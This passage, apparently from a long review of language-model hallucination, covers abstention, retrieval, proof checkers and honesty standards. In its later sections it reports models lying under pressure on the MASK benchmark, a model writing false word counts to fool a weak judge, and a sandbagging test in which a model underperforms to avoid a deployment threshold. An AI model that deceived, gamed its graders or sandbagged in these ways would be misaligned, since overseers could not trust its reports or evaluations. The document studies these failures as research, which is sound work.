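The study only partly supports the claim that models guess even when they can detect that they shouldn't answer. These models wrongly declined about a third of the answerable questions, so they were poor at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions as well as too likely to answer. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. A model can check whether a passage mentions a company's revenue by reading it. But "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?" has an answer, and a model has to determine whether it has learned that date. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the same components indicate when a model hasn't learned a fact.

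### Which theorems abstention escapes, and at what cost

A model that is allowed to abstain avoids both the diagonal argument and the lower bounds for calibrated models. It avoids the bounds by matching its training text less closely. That mismatch does not in itself harm users, who have no reason to want a model to name dates as often as its training text does.

Confidence calibration is worth pursuing, and the theorems don't rule it out. The training that Damani and colleagues used improves the match between stated confidence and accuracy, but has no term for matching the statistics of the original training text. A model's stated confidence can therefore match its accuracy, which is what matters to users, even if the model lacks the calibration to that text that would force it to hallucinate.

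Abstaining does not avoid the trade-off between validity and breadth. A model that declines to make any doubtful statement will leave out some true ones, which is the loss of breadth that the theorems describe. The bound for multiple-choice questions also applies in full when each question has exactly one acceptable reply and that reply is never "I don't know".

The first drawback of abstaining is that the model answers fewer questions. Part of that loss is unavoidable for questions that no algorithm can settle in general, however good the model. For ordinary facts, the loss depends on how well the model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. In the invented example above, the model withheld 18 correct answers along with 12 wrong ones because it gave all 30 the same chance of being right. A model that could tell them apart would have kept all 18.

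Misjudged confidence causes the opposite problem, in which errors are accepted as knowledge. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a check that blocked an answer if the average of three signs of support was too low: how consistent the answer was across repeated attempts, how well it survived a rewording of the question, and how much it overlapped with the supplied text. The test used only 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o often picked one and gave the same answer consistently. Because that answer also had support in the text, the check let it through on 7 out of 10 such questions. Telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all of these errors, though the model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered.

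Errors of this kind also make abstention thresholds unreliable. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure, a user who sets a 90% threshold will still receive those answers, and three in ten will be wrong. A model that is well calibrated on one set of questions may be poorly calibrated on another, as the gap between 0.03 and 0.21 in Damani and colleagues' results shows.

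Developers also have to consider whether people want a chatbot that admits uncertainty. On AA-Omniscience's difficult questions, Gemini 4 Carbon failed to give a complete answer more than a third of the time, which someone who wanted an answer may see as a defect. If raters or users prefer confident replies without checking them, training on their preferences will teach the model to sound confident. This would fit Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that a version of Mistral-7B trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, although they didn't isolate the effect of confident wording. People may not want precise probabilities either. Kalai and colleagues point out that it would be odd for an assistant to say it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

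People want different thresholds, and the same person may want different ones at different times. Someone stuck on a quiz question may prefer a 30% guess to nothing, while a nurse checking a dose may want no answer below 99%. A behaviorally calibrated model could serve both if they told it their thresholds. But the nurse would also have to trust that the model can tell a 99% chance of being right from a 90% one, and an auditor would need hundreds of answers at the 99% level to check that.

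## Looking answers up and checking them with tools

An assistant that is unsure of a drug dose may be able to look it up instead of guessing or abstaining. Xu and colleagues exempt models with such outside help from their theorem about all computable models. They call this help potentially effective but leave open how well it scales to real tasks.

### How retrieval works

Developers call the combination of a search step and a language model retrieval-augmented generation. It usually works like this:

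1. The system turns the user's question into a query, which may be a few keywords or a list of numbers representing the question's meaning.
2. A search program compares the query with a collection of documents and returns the passages that match best.
3. The system adds those passages to the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer based on the passages, often with citations.

A model with web search may repeat the first steps several times, changing its query after reading the early results.

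If a model is asked "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?", a search might return a register entry that gives 1 April. The bounds for arbitrary facts assume that nothing available to the model indicates which unseen date is right. That assumption is false once the model has the register entry, so the model only has to copy the date.

Das and Srivastava suggest treating the model and its search tool as one system, so that a fact counts as seen if it is in either the training data or the searchable documents. Suppose people ask about 1,000 birthdays equally often, the training data contain 800 of them, and a searchable register contains 150 of the rest. Adding the register reduces the share of questions about unseen facts from 20% to 5%. For the remaining 50 people, any date the system gives is still a guess.

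Retrieval can also help with facts that were in the training data. Kalai and Vempala think consulting a database is worthwhile even if it was built only from the training data. Such a database adds no new facts, but it stores facts that a model of limited capacity may have stored badly, such as the title of a moderately cited article.

Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" that a model must make errors about a relevant passage once it is in the prompt. A program could filter out answers that don't match the source, as with summaries. This check is trivial for a date in a register but much harder for a paraphrase of a forty-page paper.

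### When the search fails or the source is wrong

Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess, because their result about test scores also applies to models that can search. They add that search may not help with miscalculations, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

At other times the search finds misleading information. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* lists incomplete, conflicting and outdated sources as limits on outside knowledge. If the register has swapped the day and month of Mia Holdner's birthday, the assistant will give the wrong date with a citation, which may make the error more convincing. When sources conflict, an assistant can report the disagreement, but in Hintsanen's test GPT-4o often picked one side.

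When the world changes, a model's memory can become wrong while its source remains correct. Retrieval is then a better remedy than more training, since somebody can correct a register entry in a minute. But the system has to search even when the model is confident in its answer, because nothing in the model's memory shows that a fact is outdated.

### Answers with and without search

Lawyers ran into these problems early. Kalai and Vempala mention a 2023 case in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases they believed were real. In 2025 Magesh and colleagues assessed the reliability of leading AI tools for legal research. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reuses 200 of that study's questions in a test that also covers research papers, medical guidelines and programming.

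The test has 950 opening questions. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then takes up to five claims from each reply, finds the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support what the model wrote. For programming questions, the test measures the share of replies that use an invented package, function or argument.

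Fan and colleagues ran two models both with and without web search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking. Both companies have since released stronger models. The hallucination rates were:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
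| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. It didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking with legal cases or Opus 4.5 with programming, where the small increases may be due to chance.

These figures overstate how often the models stated falsehoods. A true claim with a misremembered citation counts as a hallucination, and a model without search has to cite from memory. The judge is also imperfect. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

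On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share whose content the source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. So GPT-5.2-thinking usually cited a real paper but described its content wrongly about half the time. Fan and colleagues say this is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages, which probably explains its lower rate of unsupported content. A model that has seen only a title and an abstract doesn't really have the source to consult, so these errors don't contradict Kalai and Vempala's remark.

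The model's context does include its own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later in the conversation. In the three fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose with each turn.

Search works much better on short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the maximum because an estimated 3% of the questions are faulty. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% without search. SimpleQA asks for single undisputed facts, so the model only has to find the right page and copy a name or a date.

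A model also has to recognise when it needs to search. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often abstained when asked about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. They suggest that an obscure item leaves enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess. If so, a model is likely to skip the lookup on the questions where it would help most.

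### What a database has in common with an oracle

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) makes a much stronger claim for retrieval. It describes three limits on models that work alone. One comes from the diagonal argument, another from the halting problem, and the third from finite capacity, since a model can't store a random text longer than its own description. The paper argues that retrieval provides an "absolute escape" because it turns a model into what computer scientists call an oracle machine.

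Their Oracle Escape Theorem states that there is a ground truth on which every ordinary model errs but a model with an oracle never does. For each ordinary model, the proof picks a question and has the oracle contradict the model's answer. It defines the correct answer to every question as whatever the oracle gives, so the model with the oracle is always right because it repeats the oracle's answers.

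The second half of the theorem is true by definition, so it provides no evidence about real search tools. The first half requires an oracle that contradicts every ordinary model on some question. Such an oracle exists, but no program can compute it, and the same is true of the assignment of answers in the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues.

A database is much weaker because it has a finite number of entries, so an ordinary program could contain all of it. A model combined with a fixed database is therefore a computable system, and the diagonal argument still applies. Some ground truth agrees with every entry in the database but contradicts the system's answer to another question, unless the system abstains on that question. Looking answers up therefore avoids the theorem's result only for questions that the database answers.

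An oracle is also always right, and a machine that consults one never misreads the reply. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the small open-weight model Mistral-7B answered 1,000 questions from a database of invented scientific facts, such as that the element Aurorium is a superconductor at room temperature. Even though the database defined the truth, the model got about 14 answers wrong, an accuracy of about 98.6%. With 15% of the data corrupted, the system's robustness score was 76.5%.

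Shi and colleagues raised that score to 92.3% by also training the model on the facts that users requested most, though accuracy with clean data fell slightly, to 96.5%. After this training, the model gave less weight to the retrieved text, which helps when the database is wrong and the model's memory is right but would presumably do harm when somebody has corrected the database and the model's memory is out of date.

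### The open-world argument

Bowen Xu argues, without using a diagonal argument, that hallucination is inevitable in an open world. In a closed world, future questions resemble the training data, and more data can make errors rare, as Suzuki and colleagues proved. In an open world, time, space and the range of possible tasks have no bounds, so past data may be a poor guide to future questions. Bertrand Russell's example was a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and concludes that it always will be, but one day the farmer kills it.

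The paper separates three sources of error:

- The world changes. A model that still names Chang'an as the capital of China has outdated knowledge, which Bowen Xu doesn't count as hallucination.
- The model misremembers something in its training data. This is a hallucination, but developers can correct it in principle.
- The model generalizes wrongly to a case its training data didn't cover. This is the kind of hallucination that the paper considers inevitable.

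Retrieval reduces all three, since it supplies current facts, corrects faulty memories and replaces some generalizations with records. The argument still holds for things nobody has observed yet, such as conditions on an unexplored planet, one of the paper's examples, because there is no record to retrieve.

But the argument shows only that finite experience never guarantees a correct prediction. It gives no error rate and doesn't show that a system has to present its predictions as facts. The turkey could reasonably have expected its next meal with 99% confidence, given its evidence.

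Bowen Xu replies that "I don't know" is no solution, because a useful machine must go beyond its records. In Xu's example, a machine told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. It should, but the answer follows logically from the two premises, so a machine that gives it runs no risk of hallucinating. The example shows that a machine can safely go beyond its records when it has a valid rule, but not that it has to make unsafe generalizations to be useful.

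The paper also dismisses detectors, on the grounds that a detector trained on examples also has to generalize and can fail on new cases. That objection holds for trained detectors but not for checks that follow fixed rules.

### Calculators and proof checkers

A calculator is the simplest such check. *T1* (2025) compares two ways for a model to judge whether a + b = c is true. Without a tool, the information that a nearly optimal model must store about its training examples grows at least as fast as M³, where M measures the size of the problem. With a tool that checks the sum, it needs to store none. The theorem assumes that the model uses the tool correctly, which includes picking out the right numbers when a question is written in ordinary words.

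Proof checkers extend this to most of mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or models write statements and proofs in a formal notation. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results, however plausible the proof looks. A model can submit many bad proofs and waste only time. The limits on coverage still apply, because the checker doesn't help when the model never finds a proof of a true statement.

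Formal proof checking protects against false statements better than any other tool. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up comes with a Lean version, so the formal theorem is correct no matter how many mistakes the models made while working on it.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example in which a model is asked to translate "There are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean and writes "prime" in place of "odd". Lean accepts the proof because there are also infinitely many primes, and it does not check the formal statement against the original sentence.

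A proof checker's guarantee also does not cover the argument that a person wrote down. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, a proof checker, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the proof had passed could conclude that the original was sound.

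Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate differs in both its content and its proof. These mismatches don't cast doubt on the theorem, and the researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But because of the mismatches, mathematicians still have to review the written proof themselves, even though a Lean proof of the theorem exists.

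### Why no program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do the translation reliably in every case. Their example is an imaginary textbook that chooses a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients. It defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

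The remark is trivial if n exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest number without one, and r refers to nothing. They argue that the passage then has no faithful translation and the translator should decline.

Work on Hilbert's tenth problem shows that one can turn any computer program into such an equation, which has a solution for n exactly when the program halts on input n. So there is an n with no solution exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding this for all programs is harder than the halting problem. Even an oracle that could tell whether a program halts on any given input would not be enough, because a program that halts on every input would leave infinitely many inputs to test. Bastounis and colleagues add further layers of "for every" and "there is" to construct passages that are harder still, with no upper limit on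 the difficulty.

Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't solve the problem. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ = n always has the solution n and 0, so the number that the textbook defines doesn't exist. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though it is about a number that doesn't exist.

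The theorem applies to a translator that must always respond, either with a faithful translation or with a correct verdict that none exists. A translator that may also answer "I don't know" can avoid every mistake, but only by leaving some translatable passages untranslated. Imamura's theorem involves the same tradeoff between errors and coverage. In this particular example, the translator could instead add "if such an n exists" to the formal statement. That changes the textbook's claim, but it does so openly, so a reader can consider whether the condition holds.

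Definitions in ordinary mathematical texts rarely encode the halting problem, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often translations go wrong in practice. The more common difficulty is that nobody has a complete formal definition of a faithful translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) uses "faithful" in its intuitive sense and doesn't look for a single authoritative translation, because natural language is ambiguous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) defines a statement's acceptable translations as those competent mathematicians would accept. Both approaches rely on human judgment about meaning.

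The work this leaves for people depends more on the number of statements than on the length of the proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, according to Bastounis and colleagues, but nobody needs to read most of them to trust the result. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, and a mathematician can compare that with its Lean version in a few minutes.

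In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. One of the Lean users who examined the results looked at a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as translated, and couldn't find a translated statement without a fatal error.

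## Honesty as a training target

A model that can search the web, run a proof checker and decline to answer will still sometimes be wrong, for example because a register has swapped someone's day and month of birth. Its developer has to decide how to treat such errors in training. If the rule is to state only what is true, any theorem showing that some falsehoods are unavoidable also shows that the model will sometimes break the rule. A model can be wrong without breaking a rule to state only what it believes, with no more confidence than it has.

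### Judging statements by their truth

Evans and colleagues favor a truthfulness standard, largely because outsiders can apply it. An auditor can check whether "4 January" is true against Mia Holdner's birth certificate, but checking whether it is honest requires knowing what the model believed, and there is no agreed way to read beliefs from a neural network.

They also describe AI "lies" without mentioning belief, as falsehoods that are actively selected for. Suppose a company rewards a sales chatbot for every phone it sells, and the chatbot ends up exaggerating the battery life. The training has selected for the exaggeration, whether or not the chatbot has any beliefs about the battery life.

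They also worry about "strategic delusion". An honesty rule would let the chatbot exaggerate as long as it believed the exaggeration, so the company could comply by training the chatbot only on the company's own brochures.

A ban on every false statement would be very strict, since it would penalize a system for repeating what all the available records say. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are false statements that were unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have known this. Applied to Mia Holdner, who was born on 1 April, the three standards give different verdicts:

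| Reply | True? | Honest? | Free of negligent falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 January", because every record swapped the day and month | No | Yes | Yes |
| "4 January", from a model that gives 1 April when asked neutrally | No | No | No |
| "15 June", a bare guess | No | No | No |
| "I don't know", from a model that has no idea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't know", from a model that gives 1 April when asked neutrally | No | No | No |

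The negligence standard agrees with honesty in every row, and an auditor can apply it to the first four by looking at the evidence the model had. The last row is harder because "I don't know" is a statement about the model itself, which an auditor can't verify without testing what the model knows. A truthfulness standard therefore loses its main practical advantage for the replies developers most want to encourage, abstentions and statements of confidence. An auditor can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy over hundreds of answers, but can't check a single "60% sure" against any public record.

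A truthfulness standard also needs somebody to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions that do this and use them for censorship and propaganda.

### A standard that an ignorant system can meet

The best argument for honesty as a training target is that a system can always be honest, however little it knows. Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, points out elsewhere that a system which believes the Earth is flat can say so without being dishonest. If it told people the Earth is round to please them, it would be dishonest, even though the statement is true.

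Honesty is also useful to listeners because it shows them what a system believes, which accidentally true statements don't. Evans notes that if an honest system states that the Earth is round, we can infer that it believes this and won't state the opposite later in the conversation. We can then correct the belief if it is wrong, whereas a system that states whatever suits the occasion gives us no stable belief to correct.

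Some researchers now define honesty with almost no reference to truth. Ni, Bi and colleagues, in *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, describe it as a model's ability to recognize the boundaries of its knowledge and express calibrated confidence. A model that knows nothing about birthdays can meet this definition as well as one that has memorized them all.

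An honest system can still tell a nurse the wrong dose. Users need a system that is both honest and knowledgeable, and training for one doesn't guarantee the other. A developer can reasonably demand honesty in every reply, but to be right in every reply, a system would have to know everything or decline to answer many questions.

### Whether a calibrated model has to lie

Kalai and Vempala suggest that even honesty may have a statistical limit. In their usage, a model "may be said to *lie*" when its statements disagree with its training data. If those data were perfectly consistent with the facts, they argue, every falsehood would also be a lie, so their lower bound on hallucination would also be a lower bound on how often a calibrated model lies.

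The spreader, the perfectly calibrated model of birthdays described earlier, shows the problem with this. It can produce 364,000 false statements about 1,000 people. Its training data mention only four of those people, so only 4 × 364 = 1,456 of the false statements contradict the data. The spreader hallucinates in 19.9% of its output but contradicts its training data in only about 0.08%.

Kalai and Vempala presumably mean that the other statements contradict the facts the data were drawn from. This is true, but no one could tell from the data, so "lie" here means only "falsehood".

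To lie in the usual sense, a model must also believe that its statement is false, and a model that gives a different date on each attempt has no such belief. The MASK benchmark (Ren et al.) therefore records "no belief" if a model answers neutral questions inconsistently, and doesn't count its statement as a lie.

One might object that such a model does have a relevant belief. If its probabilities are accurate, it assigns "15 June" a 364 in 365 chance of being false. A person who believed this and still stated "15 June" without qualification would be saying something they thought was almost certainly wrong. The objection is good, and it leaves the speaker's intention as the main difference between a guess and a lie.

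A base model continuing a page of birthday notices only produces text that resembles the page, so it has no listener to deceive. But if raters preferred a confident date to an admission of ignorance when an assistant was trained, its training selected for replies that make people accept guesses. Such a reply is close to a lie in the sense of Evans and colleagues, even though nobody wanted the date to be wrong.

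Presenting a guess as knowledge would mislead the user, and no theorem requires an assistant to do so. An assistant can depart from its training text and reply, "I have no record of this, so any date would be a guess."

### Signs of doubt inside a model

The accusation of lying would be stronger if a model had clear internal signs that its statement was false. Kalai and Vempala cite work from 2022 and 2023 reporting that models "know when they're hallucinating". That work used a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. Kalai and Vempala find this unsurprising, because even a superintelligent model should hallucinate if its only goal is to predict text accurately. It would write a false post about someone's lunch because such posts are likely, not because it mistook the post for fact.

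Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the signs exist but are often weak. Nguyen and colleagues found that their models had information about whether a question was answerable but didn't fully use it. They didn't test whether a model can tell that it never learned a date.

The measurements by Damani and colleagues are closer to that case. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but a simple probe of the model's internal state did barely better than chance. A model whose internal sign of doubt is this unreliable differs from a person who knows the date and gives another.

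Agreement between repeated answers is another sign. Ni and colleagues use it in the first stage of their training method, which teaches a model to express its internal confidence without anyone having to know the right answers. The second stage calibrates that confidence using answers marked as right or wrong. Agreement alone isn't enough, since a model trained on swapped records would give "4 January" every time.

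These signs matter for training even when they are too weak to justify calling an error a lie. A developer can reasonably require a model to report doubt it can detect, but not doubt that leaves no trace in the model.

### Measuring lies under pressure

MASK was designed to find cases in which a model's belief is clear and its statement differs. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. They published 1,000 of these and kept 500 back, to detect models that had become too closely fitted to the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test has three steps:

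1. A pressure prompt creates a situation in which a false statement would be useful, for example in a grant proposal or a press release.
2. Neutral questions ask the model about the same proposition three times. If the answer is yes or no, two indirect questions also check whether the belief is consistent.
3. A second language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the value given under pressure with the one given neutrally.

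*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes several forms of pressure. Some prompts give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. Others ask it to defend a falsehood it has already stated, invent statistics or continue a draft that contains false claims. Ren and colleagues avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests", which might change what the model believes.

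Ten well-known models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the results do show that a model can give a wrong answer when it has the right one available. None of the theorems predicts this failure or shows that it is unavoidable.

There are two reasons to be careful with the numbers. First, Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't test for it separately. Second, a model that drafts a false press release on request resembles a ghostwriter, and one could argue that the client is the liar. To check their labels, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier reply had been honest. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This suggests that GPT-4o could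 usually identify its own false statements, but it doesn't settle who was responsible for them.

The other problem with MASK is that evasions and missing beliefs raise its honesty score, which is the share of examples on which a model doesn't lie. A model that refused every request would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Claude therefore evaded, refused or had no settled belief in at least 27% of cases.

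This may also partly explain the finding that models trained with more computing power were less honest. Larger models gave consistent answers to the neutral questions more often. A model can only lie in this test if it has a consistent belief, so larger models have more opportunities to lie.

Ren and colleagues tried two ways of making small Llama 2 models more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8% for the 13-billion-parameter one. They also compared the models' internal activity under honest and dishonest prompts, then trained the models to shift towards the honest pattern, which raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1% respectively. The models still lied often with either method, but neither method taught them new facts, so honesty can improve without any gain in knowledge.

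### Rewarding an admission

OpenAI has tried to train honesty separately from a reply's other goals. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated on a task.

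Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect this to work even when the judge is easy to fool. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of passing by tricking the tests, tricking the tests earns more reward on average. If a false denial in the confession would also fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy if the model can show how it tricked the tests.

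One experiment tested this with a task that required sentences of particular lengths and a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge often accepted it. The answers got worse during training, as measured by a stronger judge. The same weak judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

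In various tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate of misbehavior, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, it failed to admit about 9% of its misbehavior, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth of them, it failed to admit 44%.

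According to OpenAI, when models failed to confess, it was almost always because they were confused, either by ambiguous instructions or because they did not recognize their mistake. This limits what confessions can do about hallucination. A model that guessed a birthday may be able to report that it did, but a model that learned the wrong date would be honestly mistaken in both its answer and its confession.

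Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to name an instruction it had broken, instead of writing that it was unsure. Its confessions changed little when it had behaved well, so training didn't simply teach it to confess to everything. These results came from a newer version of the method.

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. The main answer can still contain an invented date, and a user who sees only that answer is no better off. A model may also answer every question in the report honestly and leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept, but it is good evidence that a model can learn to report its failures more accurately while its main answers get worse.

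### Punishing every falsehood alike

The confession experiments are relevant to an old argument against penalizing all false statements equally. Such a penalty encourages the model to stay silent whenever it is unsure. A possibly worse problem is that the penalty applies only to falsehoods that someone notices.

Suppose a developer deducts four points for every falsehood that a rater catches, and raters catch one in four. On average, the model loses one point for a falsehood it doesn't admit and four for one it does, so training discourages admissions. The model can halve its expected penalty by making half as many errors or by making raters half as likely to catch each one, and both earn the same reward. The false word counts in OpenAI's experiment are a small example of the second strategy, because they made bad sentences look compliant to the judge without improving them.

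Penalizing lies more than mistakes would avoid some of this, and it would match how people usually treat each other. But a model can then gain by appearing not to know, so training may favor models whose knowledge is hard to detect.

MASK has a loophole of this kind. If a model gave inconsistent answers to the neutral questions, MASK would classify it as having "no belief" and could never count its statements as lies. Nobody has reported that models do this, but a developer who trained a model to get a good MASK score would be rewarding inconsistent answers.

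A clearer example is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model is told that the company won't deploy any model that scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. A rater who sees only the wrong answers would take them for honest errors. On this test, confessions appeared to get worse with training. Barak and colleagues read the cases and found that most were borderline. The model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit, and that reason is what distinguishes deceit from ignorance.

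The reply has less force when the developer knows the right answers. Under the Brier-based reward described earlier, a model earns 1 for giving the right answer with full confidence and 0 for giving the same answer with zero confidence. Feigning ignorance therefore lowers the reward, as does bluffing. But this only works when training on questions whose answers somebody has checked. For other questions, developers have to rely on indirect tests, such as asking the same question when nothing depends on the answer.

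The negligence standard is a reasonable compromise. It judges a model by what it could feasibly have known, so a model that appears ignorant is still at fault if the register was in its prompt. It doesn't penalize a model for a swapped date that no available evidence contradicted. Someone still has to decide what was feasible, which is often unclear for knowledge stored inside a large network.

### What developers ask of their models

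OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Neither company promises in its honesty rules that a model will never be wrong.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. All three concern the model itself, so the value is mostly a duty of disclosure. An August update, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, had already added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and clarified how to handle questions with false premises.

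*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists honesty and factuality as separate default behaviors in the Spec. It also calls the Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. That is a sensible way to describe accuracy, since a model can approach perfect accuracy without ever reaching it, but it fits lying less well because a model could in principle stop lying altogether.

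The Spec also ranks its rules by how easily others can override them. In the February 2025 version, the rules against lying and factual errors were user-level, meaning users could override them, while "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). A user has to override a user-level rule explicitly, but context alone can outweigh a guideline (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). There are good reasons to allow overrides, since a user may want fiction or a short answer without caveats. But this ranking gave the least protection to expressing uncertainty, the duty that matters most for hallucination.

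In its constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic treats honesty as part of Claude's ethics and sets "high standards" for it. An outside summary, *Claude’s Constitution*, lists these qualities as being truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive, non-manipulative and free of epistemic cowardice, which means being deliberately vague to avoid taking a position. The last quality is the most relevant to feigned ignorance, because by that standard an evasive answer is a failure of honesty. MASK, by contrast, gives evasions the same credit as truthful answers.

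Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as rules of action, contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the difference has grown. Rules are easier to test one reply at a time. However, Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in difficult cases. One difficult case would be a user asking for a confident guess with no caveats.

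The theorems affect these duties very unevenly:

| Duty | Limit set by the theorems |
|---|---|
| Answer every question and never state a falsehood | No computable model can do this for some sets of questions |
| Never state a falsehood, but abstain when necessary | Possible, with limits on coverage |
| State confidence that matches accuracy | None |
| Never state what one believes to be false | None |
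| Report what one did and where one is unsure | None |

A model can always be calibrated by stating its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Making the stated confidence informative is harder, and the coverage results do apply there. No model can always put more than 50% on the right answer to questions that no algorithm can settle, because a program could then settle them by picking whichever answer got more than 50%.

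The theorems don't address deception, since they describe models by their outputs and include nothing that corresponds to a belief. The result that comes closest to limiting disclosure is from Karbasi and colleagues, who proved that no detector given only true examples can always learn whether a model is able to produce a falsehood. A model therefore can't be expected to certify that everything it might write is true, but it can still report that it searched the register for Mia Holdner and found no entry.
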